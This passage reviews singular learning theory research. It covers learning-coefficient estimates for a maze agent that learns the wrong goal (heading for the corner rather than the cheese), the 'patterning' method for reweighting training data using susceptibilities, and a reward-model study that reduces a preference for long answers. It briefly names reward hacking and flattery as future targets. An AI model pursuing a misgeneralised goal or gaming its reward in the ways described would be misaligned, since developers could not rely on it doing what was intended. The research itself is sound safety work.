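| 2a | Moves up or left by a fixed rule that ignores the cheese |
| 2b | Moves up or left, and towards the cheese if either move allows it |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese |

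As predicted, the estimated LLC rose rapidly at the transitions and was higher in later phases. In phase 1 it was 28.4 ± 5.7 across 25 training runs. In phase 3 it fell gradually in every run while the policy hardly changed, which was not predicted.

In phases 1 and 2a, the agent has learned the wrong goal, so the experiment gives some support to the idea that a wrong goal can have a lower λ than the right one. But the estimate for phase 1 may be too low, because the policy in that phase is not at a local minimum of the regret. If the cheese is in the corner and the mouse is one step below it, half of the mouse's moves hit the left wall. Its average reward is then 1/(2−γ), or 0.91 for γ = 0.9, while the best policy earns 1. Shifting a little probability from left to up would lower the regret, and such a slope usually lowers λ̂.

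The corner-seeking policies also had higher regret than the cheese-seeking one. In the run that the paper illustrates, the cheese could be anywhere in about two-thirds of the episodes, and the agent eventually learned to go straight to it. The case that matters most for goal misgeneralisation is α = 0, where both goals give zero regret and the order of the two learning coefficients might be different. If the cheese is always in the corner, the training data don't constrain what a cheese-seeker does when the cheese is elsewhere, and this extra freedom can lower the cheese-seeker's λ.

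### Turning susceptibilities into training data

In *Patterning*, George Wang and Murfet invert the susceptibility calculation. They choose a change in the posterior average of some property and solve for the shift in the data that should produce it.

Let χ be the table of susceptibilities, with a row for each property and a column for each kind of data. Apart from a constant factor, a small change dh in the data changes the properties by dμ = χ dh. Usually there are far more kinds of data than properties, so many data changes give the same result. The pseudo-inverse χ⁺ selects the smallest of them,

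dh = χ⁺ dμ.

For example, suppose one property has susceptibilities 3 and 1 to two kinds of data, and we want to raise it by 1. Any pair of changes h_1 and h_2 to the data with 3h_1 + h_2 = 1 will do, and the smallest is h_1 = 0.3 and h_2 = 0.1. The method makes a larger change to the kind of data that affects the property more. If no kind of data affects the property, the method can't change it.

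**The induction circuit.** Wang and Murfet first applied this to the two-layer language model with three million parameters. Earlier work had linked the second principal pattern in the model's susceptibilities to the induction circuit. Wang and Murfet scored each training token on this pattern, changed how much the strongest induction tokens counted in the loss, and trained four new models for each setting.

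When these tokens were given zero weight, induction heads hardly formed. When they were given two or four times their normal weight, the heads formed earlier. Models trained with four times the weight often had three induction heads, whereas those trained on unmodified data usually had one. All these changes are in the predicted direction.

The test was not very demanding, because a network is unlikely to learn to continue repeated text if it gets no credit for doing so. Wang and Murfet compared their models with models trained on unmodified data. This does not show whether a simpler rule would work as well, such as giving more weight to every token that completes a repeated pair. Such a rule would need much less compute, since calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much as training the model. The interventions also had side effects. Suppressing induction changed the responses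 to word endings and numbers, and every reweighting in the runs the paper compares raised the loss on the original data.

They also edited the data by hand, without calculating a reweighting. Replacing each run of spaces with a single space removed most of the "fin" of spacing tokens from the susceptibility plot. Inserting long runs of closing curly brackets produced a similar fin for brackets. Simple edits can therefore change the susceptibilities when researchers already know which pattern to edit.

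### Choosing between two bracket rules

The second experiment in *Patterning* uses a task from Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in which a small transformer decides whether a string of up to 40 brackets is correctly nested. Their training data leave out strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested. A network can therefore classify every training string correctly by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. Testing the network on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned, because only the counting rule accepts them.

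When two solutions have equal loss, the free energy formula favours the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training strings that would raise the LLC of one solution more than that of the other. They calculated susceptibilities for 1,024 strings in 30 trained networks, then compared the three networks that did best on the omitted strings with the three that did worst. Under simplifying assumptions, the best weight for a string is proportional to the difference between its two susceptibilities.

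The strings with the largest differences had recognisable patterns. "Almost nested" strings, such as (()) followed by )), should raise the LLC of the nesting rule. "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and their closing brackets tend to come early. These strings should raise the LLC of the counting rule. Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them does not directly favour either rule.

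Wang and Murfet replaced some of the original negative examples with new strings of one type, and trained 100 networks on each data set.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count. With more "almost equal" strings, more networks learned to check the nesting, though many still did not. Both shifts went in the direction predicted in advance, which is the best evidence so far that LLC measurements can help choose between two algorithms that fit the same data.

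The explanation held up in only one of the two cases. "Almost nested" strings raised the estimated LLC of the nesting networks and left that of the counting networks nearly unchanged, as intended. "Almost equal" strings should have raised the LLC of the counting networks, but they lowered the LLC of all the networks tested, especially those that checked the nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation.

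λ itself probably did not change in either case. As with the attention heads tested on code, making some examples more or less common by a bounded factor does not change λ if the network fits the labels exactly. It can, however, change the curvature and therefore the estimate λ̂. With the sampler settings used here (nβ = 100 and γ = 500), a direction with curvature below 5 adds less than half of its proper share to λ̂. The experiment is therefore consistent with a preference for solutions that fill more volume at a particular sample size, but it does not show that the λ log n term was responsible.

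The method also needed a way to tell the two solutions apart. Wang and Murfet sorted their networks by accuracy on the omitted strings, whose correct labels they knew. A developer who has such labelled examples could add some to the training data. Changing the balance of ordinary examples would be more useful if the developer could recognise a few good and bad models but could not produce enough examples on which the two kinds of model give different outputs. For a hidden goal in a language model, finding even those few models may be the hardest part.

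### Reducing a reward model's preference for long answers

Developers train a reward model, which scores answers to prompts, on pairs of answers for which someone has recorded a preference. They then use its scores to train an assistant. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the first answer is preferred is

1/[1 + exp(r_2 − r_1)],

where r_1 and r_2 are the two scores. If the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the other 0.9, this probability is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29.

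Reward models' bias towards long or heavily formatted answers starts in their training data. In open preference data sets, people chose the longer answer 56 to 63 per cent of the time, and models trained on this data tend to exaggerate that mild preference. An assistant can then score higher by writing more instead of answering better.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tried to reduce this bias in a nine-billion-parameter reward model built on Google's Gemma 2. They trained it on 74,508 preference pairs from the public Skywork data set. To measure the bias, they used RM-Bench, a test with 1,327 prompts and answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct answer is more elaborate than the wrong one in Easy comparisons, matches its style in Normal ones, and is less elaborate in Hard ones, so a model that relies on style does well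 on Easy comparisons and badly on Hard ones.

The properties in this experiment were the average losses on these groups of comparisons. Wang and colleagues used susceptibilities to calculate a weight for each training pair that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, then retrained the model on the reweighted pairs. One version used three losses, and another used fifteen, with separate losses for each of five subjects. The table shows the percentage correct, averaged over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate test.

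| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three losses, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy. The model relied less on style but was no better at recognising correct answers when the styles matched.

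**Comparison with simpler methods.** Wang and colleagues also tried weights based only on answer length. These overcorrected, making accuracy higher on Hard than on Easy, and reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 much more than patterning did. This is the clearest comparison with a simpler reweighting in any of these studies. Patterning's weights correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the difference in length between the two answers.

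The closest published alternative, SteerRM, suppresses features linked to formatting inside a trained reward model, without retraining it. Its best reported gain on Hard is 10.3 points in its main version and 13.2 points when it takes the features from RM-Bench examples, as patterning in effect does. Those figures come from different reward models, so they do not show which method is better. Patterning requires far more compute, with about 2,000 GPU-hours for the susceptibilities plus the compute to train again.

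Comparing gradients would be a baseline that takes less compute. The sampler used nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000, so in any direction with curvature well below 167, the pull towards the trained weights determined how far the samples spread. If the losses are roughly linear over that distance, the covariance between two losses is close to the dot product of their gradients divided by γ, which can be computed without sampling. Testing weights based on these products would show how much the posterior adds.

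**Side effects.** Results differ widely between subjects, which the overall figures don't show. Accuracy on Easy minus accuracy on Hard, in percentage points, is a simple measure of the style bias. A negative value means the model now favours plainer answers.

| Subject | Original weights | Three losses | Fifteen losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60.6 | −0.4 | 46.5 |
| Code | 43.9 | 43.8 | 39.7 |
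| Mathematics | 67.3 | 42.1 | 27.4 |
| Harmful requests | 2.2 | −7.0 | 0.6 |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 21.4 | −36.9 | 9.9 |

The three-loss version removed the bias in chat, had no effect on code, and reversed it for harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The right response to these requests is to answer them, but when the full answer was longer than the refusal, accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent, which is close to guessing.

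Wang and colleagues were suspicious of training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. They found 2,112 pairs where the preferred answer was at least twice as long as the refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole data set. More than a quarter had negative weights. In those pairs, Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers, so the model learned to favour the refusals.

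They then set the weights of all 2,112 pairs back to 1 and trained again. The drop in accuracy shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points, and the gain on Hard remained. They had used the individual weights to find the main cause of an unwanted behaviour, and retraining confirmed it. The fifteen-loss version also avoided most of this side effect, but it lost more accuracy on RewardBench 2 and reversed the labels of 18 per cent of all pairs.

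The calculation gave the direction in which to change the weights, and Hard accuracy improved as intended. Wang and colleagues chose the three-loss target and its strength by trying several combinations. Taken literally, the linear formula predicts that the chosen weights would lower the loss by about 2 nats on Hard and 1 nat on Normal. These falls are implausible because a model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of only 0.69 nats. Wang and colleagues accept that they worked outside the range where the linear approximation is reliable.

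The same RM-Bench losses defined the target and measured the result, so the gain on Hard does not show how well the method would work on a new test of style bias. RewardBench 2 is a partial check. The team did not use its prompts to calculate the weights, but did consult its scores when choosing the settings.

The weights also worked on other models without the need to calculate new susceptibilities. On Hard, they raised accuracy by 16.0 points in a Gemma model with two billion parameters and by 13.6 points in one with 27 billion, but by only 2.8 ± 1.6 points in a Llama model with eight billion. Developers could therefore calculate weights on a small model and use them for a larger one in the same family. The transfer suggests the weights reflect features of the data, not just the geometry around one model's trained parameters.

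The study provides little evidence about degeneracy, because it does not use λ to choose the data weights and its targets are benchmark losses rather than measures of internal structure. Ji and colleagues list it among the large-model studies that had no reference for how far sampling may move the model's weights and did not separate their estimates from the Fisher information. Better accuracy after retraining shows that the data weights are useful, whether or not the samples followed the intended posterior.

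Neither patterning study tests reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers want, or emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow task makes it behave badly more widely. The reward model results cover only the model's own scores, not the behaviour of an assistant trained with it. Wang and colleagues propose targeting reward hacking in the assistant directly. They expect this to be harder than reducing style bias, because RM-Bench varies an answer's style while keeping its content fixed, whereas flattery and reward hacking are harder to separate from genuine quality.
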